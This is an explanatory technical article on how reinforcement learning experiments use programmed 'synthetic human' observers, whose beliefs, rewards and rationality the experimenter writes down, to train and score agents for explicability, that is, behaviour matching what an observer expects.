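# Synthetic human models as the standard for expected agent behaviour in reinforcement learning experiments

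## What a synthetic human is and why experiments use one

A synthetic human is a program that takes the place of a human observer in an experiment. The experimenter specifies its beliefs, goals and rule for answering questions, so all three are open to inspection. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, use such programs when they train agents to act as an observer expects, a property they call explicability. Nobody can observe a real person's expectations directly, and people are slow to answer questions about them. A program answers at once, and the experimenter can later compare the trained agent's behaviour with the exact expectations written into the program.

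*Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) motivates the problem with a drone. On a calm day the drone flies almost straight to its destination, as an observer expects. In a heavy wind that the observer doesn't know about, that flight may be impossible, and the drone can either zigzag or follow a curved path. The curved path needs fewer sharp turns and is more efficient, but the zigzag is closer to the flight the observer expected and so probably looks more normal to her. Which path is right depends on how much her expectations should count, and the drone first has to learn what they are.

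### The agent's model and the observer's model

Gong and Zhang describe the task as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for a problem in which an agent makes one decision after another. It has six parts:

- a set of states $S$ (for the drone, say, its position and speed)
- a set of actions $A$
- a transition function $T$, which gives the probability of each next state once the agent has taken an action in the current one
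- a reward function $r$, which attaches a number to each state and action
- a distribution $\rho$ over starting states
- a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less

The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Researchers also call the transition function the dynamics. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions. The trajectory's return is its discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

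Explicability needs two of these processes. The agent's model, $M_A$, contains the true dynamics $T_A$ and a reward $r_A$ that the designer engineered. The human's model of the agent, $M_A^H$, contains the dynamics she believes in, $T_A^H$, and her own reward, $r_H$. Gong and Zhang assume the two models are otherwise the same. The person watching the drone, for example, knows the right states and actions, but she believes "fly forward" moves the drone only forward, when under $T_A$ it also moves it sideways. From her model she derives an expected policy, which is roughly what a sensible agent would do if she were right about the world. The match is only rough because Gong and Zhang assume she is noisily rational, meaning that she favours better options over worse ones without always picking the best.

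At the start, the learning agent has only $r_A$. It can learn about $T_A$ by flying, but $T_A^H$ and $r_H$ are in the observer's head, so it can learn about them only from her reactions.

Such mismatches are common. Gong (2022), in *What Do You Want Me To Do?*, traces them to differences in what the person and the agent know about the world, wrong ideas about what the agent can do, and the limits of human reasoning. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, describe a self-driving car that changes lanes with sharp, calculated moves. These moves may be optimal given the car's sensing and steering, but they seem reckless to the passenger because she assumes the car has roughly the same abilities as she does.

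Kulkarni and colleagues argue that the passenger's model may lead her to expect plans that the car cannot carry out, or that would take prohibitive resources, so the agent can use the model as a guide but cannot always follow it. Gong and Zhang therefore have the agent maximise its return plus $\lambda$ times an explicability score, which measures how well its behaviour matches the expected behaviour. The constant $\lambda$ is called the reconciliation weight, and when it is zero the agent ignores the observer.

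### Expected, wanted, legible, predictable

*Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) defines explicability as how closely an agent's behaviour matches what the observer expects, given a known goal. Explicability is easy to confuse with several related ideas, and an experimenter who does so will use the synthetic human to measure the wrong property.

Preference is the most important of these. The drone's watcher expects a nearly straight flight, but she might well want the curve if someone told her about the wind. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, describe users who avoid a safe shortcut because they wrongly believe it is dangerous. A learning algorithm that assumes the users know the true dynamics will conclude that they like long routes. This false belief contaminates the data for a designer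 trying to learn what people want, but it is part of the target for a designer who wants explicable behaviour, since an agent that takes the shortcut will surprise the people watching. Gong and Zhang therefore ask which of two pieces of behaviour is more *expected*, and call the answer an expectation label. A real person may not keep this question apart from "which is better?", whereas a synthetic human does so by construction.

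In Chakraborti and colleagues' terms, legible behaviour reduces ambiguity about which goal the agent is pursuing, and predictable behaviour reduces ambiguity about which plan it will follow towards a goal the observer already knows. They illustrate the differences with a robot that cannot move backwards on a grid. If there are three possible goals, a legible first step reveals the real one. If there is one known goal, going straight to it is explicable. A detour that keeps the robot's protruding arm from hitting a wall may suit the robot better, but it is inexplicable to an observer who sees only a longer route. The detour is still predictable, because once the robot has begun it, there is only one way to finish. Where several routes look equally good to the observer, each is explicable, but she cannot predict which one the robot will take.

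Papers use "explicability" in different senses, so two papers can both report it but have measured different things. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, measured it by whether a person could attach a task, such as "collect" or "store", to each of the robot's actions. Chakraborti and colleagues object that this arguably mixes explicability with predictability, since someone can see what an action is for without having expected it. That objection seems right. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, use the word more broadly, for any behaviour whose intention the user correctly understands. They give the agent and the observer models with the same structure and measure how far the two diverge. Comparing the goals gives a measure of legibility, and comparing the plans gives a measure of predictability.

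### Learning from comparisons

The training method comes from preference-based reinforcement learning, which replaces a hand-written reward with one that the system learns from people's judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the version that most later work builds on. Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the currently estimated reward, $\hat r$.
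2. The system cuts pairs of short segments from the agent's trajectories and shows them to a person as clips of one to two seconds. She picks one, calls them equal, or says she cannot compare them.
3. A neural network that computes $\hat r$ is fitted to all the answers so far.

The fitting step rests on an assumption about how answers arise. The probability that the person picks segment $\sigma^1$ over $\sigma^2$ is

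$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s_t^2, a_t^2)}.$$

The formula gives a probability of one half if the two segments have equal total reward, and the probability moves toward 0 or 1 as the gap widens. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to maximize the probability of the answers people gave. To reduce the number of questions, Christiano and colleagues train several reward networks and ask about the pairs on which the networks disagree most, though they found that this made performance worse on some tasks.

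Gong and Zhang keep this loop but ask which segment is more expected. The learned function is now only part of the reward. They call it a surrogate reward, $u_H$, and add it to the engineered reward with weight $\lambda$. It represents the observer's believed dynamics and her expected policy together, so the agent doesn't have to learn them separately. They write that learning both is possible but impractical in realistic domains.

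### Why researchers simulate the observer

Contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and each experiment used between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. That is manageable for training one agent, but comparing methods takes many more runs. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested two algorithms in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference-based learning, against six kinds of simulated teacher on four tasks, with ten runs of each combination, for a total of 480 training runs. At half an hour of answering per run, people would have needed 240 hours, not counting any experiments on how to choose queries.

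Some experiments need more comparisons than people can practically make. For its largest dataset, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses every possible pair from 324 trajectories, or 52,326 comparisons. A person taking three to five seconds on each would need 44 to 73 hours without a break. The paper gives scale and reproducibility as its reasons for generating the preferences automatically. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) gives cost as the reason and treats synthetic labels as the standard approach. The practice continues in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), which adapts the simulated teachers from B-Pref to a new form of feedback.

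Reproducibility is especially important in experiments on expectations, because people revise their expectations as they watch an agent. Shaheen and colleagues ran a trial with 211 participants on how beliefs about dynamics shape feedback. They never showed participants a plan being carried out, to keep the participants' understanding from changing during the trial. A synthetic human's beliefs stay the same however many questions it answers, unless the experimenter programs them to change.

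Researchers would have a reason to use synthetic humans even if they could afford any number of participants. Measuring how well an agent has learned a person's reward requires knowing that reward, and Lee and colleagues point out that researchers have no such access to a real person's. Christiano and colleagues make the same distinction in their own evaluation. They can measure the agent's success numerically when they know the reward behind the preferences, but otherwise they can only have people judge its behaviour. Expectations are at least as hard to evaluate. Many benchmark tasks come with a reward function that can stand in for a person's wishes, but none comes with a record of what an observer believes about the environment, such as its wind.

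A synthetic human therefore has two uses. It provides the answers during training and the standard for scoring the finished policy afterwards. Experiments often use the same model for both. In Gong and Zhang's navigation experiments, one human model per map produces the expectation labels and also enters the formula for the explicability score. The two models can also differ. One of the teachers in B-Pref gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, yet Lee and colleagues score the trained agent on the underlying, error-free reward. Readers should check which model was used for each purpose, because if the same model was used for both, a high score mainly shows that the method recovered what the experimenter had put in.

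Authors use "ground truth" for two things. Shaheen and colleagues use it for the true dynamics, meaning the way the world actually responds, while Zhang and colleagues use it for the labels their simulated observer produced. The difference matters little in a benchmark such as B-Pref, because the simulated teacher judges by the task's own reward and has no false beliefs about the world. In an explicability experiment, the experimenter makes the two conflict on purpose. On one of Gong and Zhang's maps, the agent moves well on ice and gets stuck in sand, but in the synthetic human's model it slips on ice and crosses sand easily. A route over the sand is then correct by the human model and very poor under the true dynamics. Below, "true dynamics" always refers to the world, and "human model" refers to the model the experimenter gives the synthetic human.

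### From planning to reinforcement learning

The idea predates its use in reinforcement learning. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, credit Zhang and colleagues with introducing explicability in a paper first posted in 2015 and usually cited as 2017. Zhang and colleagues worked in classical planning, where every action has one certain outcome and a solution is a fixed list of actions.

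Zhang and colleagues had already used a simulated observer. They put a rover on a small grid, told the observer the rover's public goal, and gave the rover extra places to visit that the observer didn't know about. A program then labelled an action inexplicable whenever it failed to shorten the remaining plan for the public goal. They used these labels both to train the rover's model of the observer and to grade the plans the rover then chose. In a separate study, 13 people labelled the plans of a physical robot that built towers from blocks. Kulkarni and colleagues instead had a modeller write the human's model by hand and derive the expected plans from it, and had human subjects score the robot's plans.

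In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (2020), Gong and Zhang took the step towards learning by jointly inferring people's rewards and their mistaken beliefs about a robot from ratings of its behaviour. *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, a 2021 abstract for the machine learning conference ICML, then treated explicability as a policy search problem, and the full paper followed in 2022.

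When outcomes are certain, an experimenter can compare the agent's plan with the expected plan. In a gusty wind, the same policy produces a different trajectory on every flight, so Gong and Zhang compare distributions of trajectories. Their synthetic human therefore has to assign a probability to any trajectory the agent might produce. A rule that only marks actions as explicable or not, like the one for the rover, can't do this, so the experimenter has to give the synthetic human its own dynamics and policy.

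## Writing down what the simulated observer believes

A small invented task shows what goes into a synthetic human. An agent receives +100 for reaching a goal, −100 for falling into a pit and −1 for each step, the values that Gong and Zhang use in their navigation tasks. A three-step path along the edge of the pit returns 97, and a five-step detour returns 95. Under the true dynamics the agent never slips, so the edge path is better by 2 points.

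The observer believes that an agent on the edge path has one chance in three of slipping into the pit. A fall ends the run and, to keep the sums simple, counts as −100 however many steps came before it. She therefore values the edge path at

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 97+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-100)\approx 31.3,$$

while the detour is still worth 95 to her. If she is noisily rational with rationality constant $\beta$, she expects the detour with probability

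$$P(\text{detour})=\frac{e^{95\beta}}{e^{95\beta}+e^{31.3\beta}},$$

which is 0.8 when $\beta=0.0218$. She expects the agent's best path only one time in five.

To get that number, the experimenter had to choose a reward, how likely the observer thinks a slip is, what she can see and how well she reasons. The experimenter could have chosen any of these differently.

### Which part differs from the truth

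The simulated observer's false belief is usually about the dynamics. In the lunar lander task of Gong's thesis, a wind pushes the craft to the right, but the synthetic human believes the craft is flying in a vacuum. In two of the thesis's locomotion tasks, noise disturbs some of the agent's movements, but the synthetic human believes the body is reliable. Errors like these are easy to state and produce a clear conflict between the best behaviour and the expected one. They are also realistic in kind, since *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that priming people's beliefs about a car's abilities changed the preferences they gave.

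In their 2022 experiments, Gong and Zhang altered only the dynamics and kept the reward the same, which leaves open how a method copes with an observer who also wants something different. They argued that this shouldn't matter because the surrogate reward can encode both kinds of difference. Their derivation shows that the function can represent both, but one kind could still be harder to learn for a network fitted to a limited number of labels.

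The experimenter can instead change the observer's reward, which is reasonable because an engineered reward rarely contains everything a person cares about. But a changed reward can produce the same expectations as a false belief. Suppose the observer knows that the agent never slips, but dislikes seeing it walk beside a pit and assigns this a penalty of 65.7 points. She also values the edge path at 31.3 and expects the detour with probability 0.8.

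An observer with a mistaken belief is still different from one with an unusual preference, and *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives an example of why this matters. A robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the robot's supervisor believes the reverse. If the reward is for pressing a switch, any reward that leads to the safe state in her model sends the real robot to the unsafe one. Since no single "true reward" is right in both models, an experimenter who describes her mistake as an unusual preference will get the wrong behaviour.

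An observer may also not know what state the agent is in. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents this with a belief function that takes each observation and returns a probability for every trajectory that might have produced it. Someone who sees only the agent's arrival at the goal would have to split her belief between the edge path and the detour. This is closer to how people watch robots, but it makes agreement harder to interpret, since an agent can avoid surprising her by doing the surprising part out of sight. Gong and Zhang avoid the problem by assuming that she sees every state and action. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) describes planning for an observer who may miss some states. In its explicability task, the agent goes straight to a cell the observer can see that fits all three possible goals,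 and she soon stops suspecting that it is moving at random.

Finally, the observer may reason badly. Chakraborti and colleagues note that almost all the related work up to 2018 assumed perfectly rational observers, while models learned from people's feedback probably absorb people's computational limits as well. Noisy rationality is the common compromise. Gong and Zhang adopt it but grant that it may describe people imperfectly because people have cognitive biases. It can also make an observer's predictions wrong when she has no false beliefs. With $\beta=0.0218$, an observer who knows that the agent never slips expects the edge path only 51% of the time, because a 2-point advantage barely changes the probabilities at that level of noise, so almost half her predictions are wrong.

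Mechergui and Sreedharan give the human a domain model, which contains her beliefs about the task, and a separate planning function, which turns a model into the set of policies she thinks the robot might choose. I can't think of a good reason to merge the two in an experiment, since a wrong expectation can come from either one.

### How large the error is, and how long it lasts

A larger false belief doesn't always have a larger effect on what the observer expects. In the two-path task, she thinks the detour is the better choice once she believes the chance of slipping is above about 1%. If she always expected the best path, she would give the same answers whether she believed the chance was 2% or 60%. With noise, the size of her belief makes some difference, and she expects the detour with probability 0.60 if she believes the chance is 10% and 0.89 if she believes it is 50%. Experimenters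 should therefore report how much the false belief changes the expected policy, as well as how much the believed dynamics differ from the true ones. Small errors may not change the expected policy, while large errors make a method's benefit easy to see but may be rarer in people than in experiments.

Most synthetic humans keep the same beliefs throughout, which may fairly describe someone who already knows the system but leaves out learning. Suppose the observer's belief that the chance of slipping is one in three is as strong as if she had seen three earlier walks along the edge, one of which ended in a fall. After watching ten safe walks, she would put the chance of slipping at 1 in 13, and the probability that she expects the detour would drop from 0.80 to 0.57. A surrogate reward fitted to all her labels together would not describe her accurately at the start or at the end. Chakraborti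 and colleagues suspect that people's need for explicable behaviour will shrink as they get used to an agent's quirks, a change that an observer with fixed beliefs can't reproduce.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), for example, models an observer whose beliefs change. The observer starts with every combination of goal and starting state, and after each action multiplies the weight of each combination by the probability of that action under that combination. This observer learns about the agent's goal and situation. For explicability, the experimenter would need the observer to update its beliefs about the dynamics in a similar way, and would have to decide how fast with little to base that decision on.

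The last choice is whether to simulate one observer or many. Gong and Zhang assume a single observer, which suits a car tuned to its owner. For an agent that many people watch, an average observer can mislead. Suppose half of a population believes the agent never slips and half believes it has a two-thirds chance of slipping. The average belief is still one third, but the two halves expect the detour with probabilities 0.49 and 0.94. These average 0.72, not the 0.80 that an observer with the average belief would expect, and a single figure doesn't show that the halves disagree.

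### Models written by hand and models given to the agent

Experimenters invented most of the beliefs described so far. Writing beliefs by hand is easy, but an experimenter usually picks a misunderstanding that her method can address. Mechergui and Sreedharan made their human models by slightly modifying five kinds of grid task. In one, the human doesn't know about a moving walkway, and in others she is wrong about obstacles, terrain or the available paths. These mistakes are plausible, but they weren't sampled from real people.

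Planning methods often receive the human's model as an input. Sreedharan and colleagues treat the mental model as a planning model of the agent's task and goals, so a planner can derive the expected plan from it and compare the model with the agent's own. A person may have written both this model and a synthetic human by hand, but the planner has direct access to the beliefs in the model, while a learning agent receives only the synthetic human's answers. A good result with such a planner therefore does not address the problem of finding out what people expect.

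Mechergui and Sreedharan assume access to the human's model because other researchers have already worked on learning it. They cite two methods, one that infers beliefs from people's actions and one that infers them from people's ratings of a robot. How much the assumption limits their approach depends on how well those methods work.

### Inferring believed dynamics from actions

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, start from the idea that a person's clumsy actions may be nearly optimal in the world as she imagines it. Her choice of action carries information about that imagined world. Observing what happens next doesn't reveal it, because the outcome she expected never occurred.

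They assume that she picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$. Here $Q$ is the long-run value of the action under her believed dynamics $T$:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a).$$

The inference then goes as follows:

1. The person performs several tasks whose rewards the researchers know, and they record her states and actions.
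2. They set up an adjustable value function $Q_i$ for each task and one adjustable $T$ that all the tasks share.
3. An optimiser changes the value functions to make her recorded actions probable. It also pays a penalty wherever the two sides of the equation above disagree, which pushes $T$ towards dynamics that would justify those values.

One task is too few to infer $T$, because if the person always heads for the same target, a $T$ that predicts arrival there whatever she does can explain her actions. Adding tasks with other targets rules this out, since the same $T$ has to fit them all. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting $T$ to outcomes that some action can really produce. She could then believe that "left" does what "down" does, but not that it carries her across the map.

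The simulated experiments were recovery tests, which check whether a method can infer what the experimenter built in. On a 7-by-7 grid, Reddy and colleagues scrambled what a simulated user thought the four movement actions did, and gave the algorithm 1,000 demonstrations per task. Accuracy rose with the number of tasks, and a scrambling that was the same everywhere was much easier to recover than one that varied from cell to cell. In a second test, the simulated user steered a point as though inertia didn't exist, so the point swung around the target or left the area. The algorithm correctly recovered the user's beliefs that there was no inertia and that the keys controlled velocity rather than acceleration.

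Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task, and each player gave five demonstrations per task. The inferred game speed was slower than the real one, which fits players who seemed to underestimate gravity. The researchers used the inferred dynamics to work out where a player was trying to go, and the computer then chose the action that would actually take the craft there. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale.

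Reddy and colleagues take this as grounds for confidence in the inferred beliefs, since nobody can check them directly. It is some evidence, but the assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft is probably easier to land whatever the player believes. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people who behave this way may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full one is too demanding. Explicability depends on what a person expects of an agent she is watching, which may differ from what these players believed about a craft they were controlling.

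The method also needs known rewards. Reddy and colleagues found that without them, learning the correct dynamics was usually too difficult. The method also assumes that the human's beliefs don't change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and treats the human as still learning.

### Inferring reward and belief from ratings

In their 2020 paper, Gong and Zhang try to infer both unknowns together. A robot produces random demonstrations, and a person rates each one. The method, called GeReL, assumes that she works out an expected policy $\tilde\pi$ from her reward and her believed dynamics, and rates a demonstration of $n$ steps at

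$$\tilde\gamma=\gamma_{\max}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\tilde\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n},$$

plus some random noise. The rating is the top mark $\gamma_{\max}$ times the geometric mean of the probabilities she gave to the robot's actions. If she gave two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, the demonstration earns 0.6 of the top mark. So although the aim is to learn what she wants, the formula treats her rating as a measure of what she expected.

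GeReL keeps one probability distribution over the weights in the observer's reward function and another over her believed dynamics. It draws samples from both, computes the policy and ratings each sample implies, and compares those ratings with her actual ones. It then shifts the distributions towards the samples that predicted her ratings well, and repeats.

Gong and Zhang first tested this on a 7-by-7 grid with a simulated human who had "up" and "down" reversed, or all four directions rotated. They compared GeReL with three alternatives. SERD, adapted here to ratings, comes from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), which had already posed the reward, the believed dynamics and the real dynamics as three separate unknowns. GeReL⁻ is GeReL with the belief fixed at the truth. MaxEnt-IRL is a standard method that learns a reward from demonstrations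 and also assumes a correct belief. For the reversed directions, the distances from the simulated human's real values were:

| Method | Reward | Believed dynamics | Expected policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| SERD | 16.43 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| GeReL⁻ | 26.72 | 0.56 | 1.46 |
| MaxEnt-IRL | 23.32 | 0.56 | 1.68 |

Both methods that assumed the observer's belief was correct learned rewards pointing in the opposite direction from the real ones. GeReL recovered the belief almost completely, but its reward error was still nearly half that of GeReL⁻. GeReL did very well in the last column, which matters most for explicability. But the simulated ratings came from the same kind of human that GeReL assumes, so the table doesn't show whether people rate this way.

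The human test used a robot that fetches coffee and may carry an umbrella in the rain, which makes a spill more likely. Some participants saw a humanoid and others a wheeled robot, with 12 valid responses in each group. The humanoid was less likely to spill in the experiment's dynamics, but participants believed the reverse. They rated the added risk of a spill at 3.58 out of 5 for the humanoid and 2.92 for the wheeled robot. They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet, by 3.67 to 2.83. From the ratings alone, GeReL reproduced the direction of both differences, while GeReL⁻ got the preference backwards. This is encouraging, but the direction of two differences between groups of 12 is a much weaker check than the distances in the table.

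### Why answers do not separate reward from belief

The observer who fears a slip and the one who dislikes the edge both expect the detour with probability 0.8, so no number of questions about those two paths will tell them apart. A third observer, who believes the chance of slipping is only 10% but is less noisy, with a rationality constant of 0.078, gives the same answers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls inferring rewards from behaviour ill-posed because many parameter settings yield the same behaviour. Letting the believed dynamics vary as well makes the problem worse.

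People may also be unable to tell by introspection whether they expect a behaviour because they want it or because they think the robot was designed that way. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot that doesn't vacuum while someone is asleep. The person might not want it to vacuum then, or might just not expect its designers to have it vacuum at night.

Reddy and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann on how hard it is to infer a person's rationality and rewards together. Gong and Zhang reply that this is impossible only when the person's way of computing is also unknown. Once the experimenter fixes it, the person's behaviour can no longer be explained by just any reward. They concede that several combinations of reward and belief may still fit, and that the known remedies all rely on assumptions from outside the data.

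Those assumptions can account for much of a method's success. In a later method that learns from comparisons, Gong tried two starting points for the inferred belief, a random one and an estimate of the true dynamics. The second gave better estimates of the belief, the reward and the policy. But Gong had made the simulated beliefs by altering the true dynamics, so that starting point matched how the simulation was built. If a person's ideas about the robot have little to do with how it really works, the same starting point might make the estimates worse.

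Another response is to keep every model that fits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats an agent's model of the world as only partly identifiable and examines which actions remain possible given that uncertainty. Gong and Zhang's surrogate reward avoids the separation.

That works as long as the situation stays the same. Suppose both observers learn that the penalty for falling into the pit is now only 10. The one who fears a slip revalues the edge path at 61.3 and expects the detour with probability 0.68, while the one who dislikes the edge still expects it with probability 0.80. A surrogate reward learned from the old labels would be right for the second observer and wrong for the first. The changed task also makes it possible to tell the observers apart, though it would take dozens of answers to distinguish 0.68 from 0.80 with any confidence.

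## Generating the simulated answers

A synthetic human with beliefs and an expected policy still needs a rule for answering which of two segments of the agent's behaviour it expected more. The rule needs as much care as the beliefs, because under the most common rule in preference-based learning, a false belief about the dynamics has no effect on the answers.

### From beliefs to a label

Gong and Zhang write that they generated their labels synthetically from the human's model, without giving a formula. Their definitions imply one, however. They define the surrogate reward so that its sum over a segment is the log-probability of that segment in the observer's model, and they assume that people choose between segments by a softmax on those sums. A synthetic human that fits both definitions works as follows:

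1. The experimenter solves the human's model $M_A^H$ for the expected policy $\pi_A^H$. For a noisily rational observer, this means computing the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action under the believed dynamics and making the action's probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$.
2. The program takes two segments from the agent's experience. The true dynamics produced them, so they may contain outcomes that the observer thought unlikely.
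3. For each segment, it adds up the log-probabilities of what the agent did and of what happened next:

$$\ell(\sigma)=\sum_t\Big[\log T_A^H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)+\log \pi_A^H(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

4. It turns the difference into the probability of calling the first segment more expected:

$$P[\sigma^1\succ\sigma^2]=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\kappa\,[\ell(\sigma^1)-\ell(\sigma^2)]\big)}.$$

5. It draws the label at random with that probability.

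The formula in step 4 is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. The answering rule's rationality constant is $\kappa$, and Gong and Zhang's learner assumes the formula with $\kappa=1$.

Suppose the observer in the two-path task expects the detour with probability 0.8 and compares a safe walk along the edge with a walk along the detour. She gave the edge path a probability of 0.2 and safe passage along it a probability of two thirds, so the edge walk has a log-probability of $\ln(0.2\times\tfrac{2}{3})=-2.01$. The detour has $\ln(0.8\times 1)=-0.22$. The difference is 1.79, so with $\kappa=1$ she calls the detour more expected with probability 0.857. This is higher than 0.8 because she was surprised both that the agent chose the edge and that it didn't fall.

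The synthetic human now has two sources of noise: the constant $\beta$, which sets how strongly she expects good actions, and $\kappa$, which sets how reliably she reports what she expected. Lowering $\kappa$ from 1 to 0.5 reduces her probability of naming the detour from 0.857 to 0.71. If the experimenter instead keeps $\kappa$ at 1 and reverses 10% of the answers at random, the probability becomes $0.9\times 0.857+0.1\times 0.143=0.786$.

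These two kinds of noise affect the learned reward differently. A learner that assumes $\kappa=1$ infers the difference between two segments from how often the observer names each one. If $\kappa$ is halved, the learner infers a difference of 0.90 for this pair instead of 1.79, and it halves every other difference too. The surrogate reward keeps its shape but is half the size, which has about the same effect as lowering the reconciliation weight. If 10% of answers are reversed, the learner infers 1.30 for this pair. It can't infer more than $\ln 9\approx 2.2$ for any pair, because the observer never names a segment more than 90% of the time, so extremely surprising behaviour looks only fairly surprising.

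An experimenter could also skip the random draw and give the learner the probability itself, 0.857, which Gong and Zhang's loss function would accept. A probability contains far more information than a choice. Estimating this one to within 0.05 from choices would take about 190 answers to the same question. People give choices, so an experiment that uses probabilities will underestimate how many questions they would have to answer.

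### Impossible steps, unequal lengths and log densities

If the observer thinks a transition is impossible, the transition's log-probability is minus infinity. One such step outweighs everything else in the segment, and if both segments contain one, the difference is undefined. This can happen often, because the experimenter has deliberately given the observer wrong beliefs. An observer who believes that a lander flies in a vacuum and that its engines are exact would think almost every windblown step impossible. A perfectly rational expected policy causes the same problem with actions, because it gives every action except the best a probability of zero.

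The simplest repair is for the observer to give every outcome at least a small probability, called a floor. The size of the floor then becomes part of the model. With a floor of one in a thousand, each "impossible" step lowers a segment's log-probability by 6.9, and with one in a million, by 13.8. The difference between the two paths was only 1.79, so an experimenter who uses a floor should report its size. Gaussian noise also avoids impossible steps, because it gives every outcome some density. Gong and Zhang add such noise to every move in their navigation tasks.

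Each step adds a log-probability, which is never above zero, so longer segments look less expected just for being longer. If every step has probability 0.9, the synthetic human calls a 25-step segment more expected than a 50-step one 93% of the time. Lee and colleagues compare only segments of equal length in B-Pref, and an explicability experiment should do the same. The edge path has three steps and the detour has five, but the experimenter can make them equal by letting the agent rest at the goal for two steps after the edge path. The observer considers those steps certain, so they add nothing to the total. Averaging the log-probabilities over the steps instead would lower the probability for the detour from 0.857 to 0.65, and the answers would no longer reflect how probable the observer thinks each trajectory is.

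Comparing trajectories of equal length also has a drawback. If the learner adds the same constant to the reward for every step, both totals rise equally and no answer changes, so the labels can't determine that constant. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows that the constant can change the best policy when episodes vary in length. An agent that loses a point per step hurries to the goal, but if the constant turns that loss into a gain, the best policy is to avoid the goal. Gong and Zhang's proof that the surrogate reward is unique relies on comparing trajectories of various lengths. In practice, they clip the learned reward to a fixed range and normalise it, which sets the constant by convention. Their agents also keep the engineered reward for reaching the goal, which probably makes the problem less severe.

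With continuous states, the model gives densities instead of probabilities, and their logarithms can be very large. Under Gaussian noise, a deviation lowers the log-density by half the square of its size in standard deviations. If the agent lands 20 cm from where the observer expected, the log-density falls by 2 when the believed standard deviation is 10 cm, but by 50 when it is 2 cm. These differences add up over a long segment, so an observer meant to be noisily rational answers almost without noise, and the expected policy hardly affects the answers. The experimenter can lower $\kappa$ to correct this, and should check on a sample of pairs how often the synthetic human chooses the less probable segment.

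### Summed reward and regret

Most simulated humans in preference-based learning compare segments by their partial return, which is the sum of the rewards the agent collected during each segment. Knox and colleagues found that nearly all recent work assumed people compare segments this way.

Partial return is a poor basis for expectation labels because it depends on what happened, not on what the observer thought would happen. The safe edge walk earns 97 and the detour earns 95, however dangerous the observer believes the edge to be. If an experimenter gives a synthetic human false beliefs about the dynamics but generates labels from summed reward, the labels will be the same as those from an observer with true beliefs.

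Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the value of state $s$ if the agent behaves optimally from then on, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is its value if the agent takes action $a$ first. Knox and colleagues give the example of two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher partial return because it ends before the crash, but the second has lower regret, and they suspect that most readers will prefer the second.

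Regret depends on the dynamics, so the experimenter can compute it from the observer's false beliefs. In the two-path task, she thinks the best option is worth 95 and the edge path 31.3, which gives the edge walk a regret of 63.7 and the detour none. With a rationality constant of 0.0218, she prefers the detour with probability 0.80. This equals the expected policy's probability for the detour, for a mathematical reason. A noisily rational policy satisfies

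$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=\beta\Big[Q(s,a)-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}\Big],$$

and the second term in the bracket is a smoothed version of the best available value. The policy part of $\ell(\sigma)$ is thus a form of negative regret under the believed dynamics, and the transition part adds the observer's surprise at the outcome.

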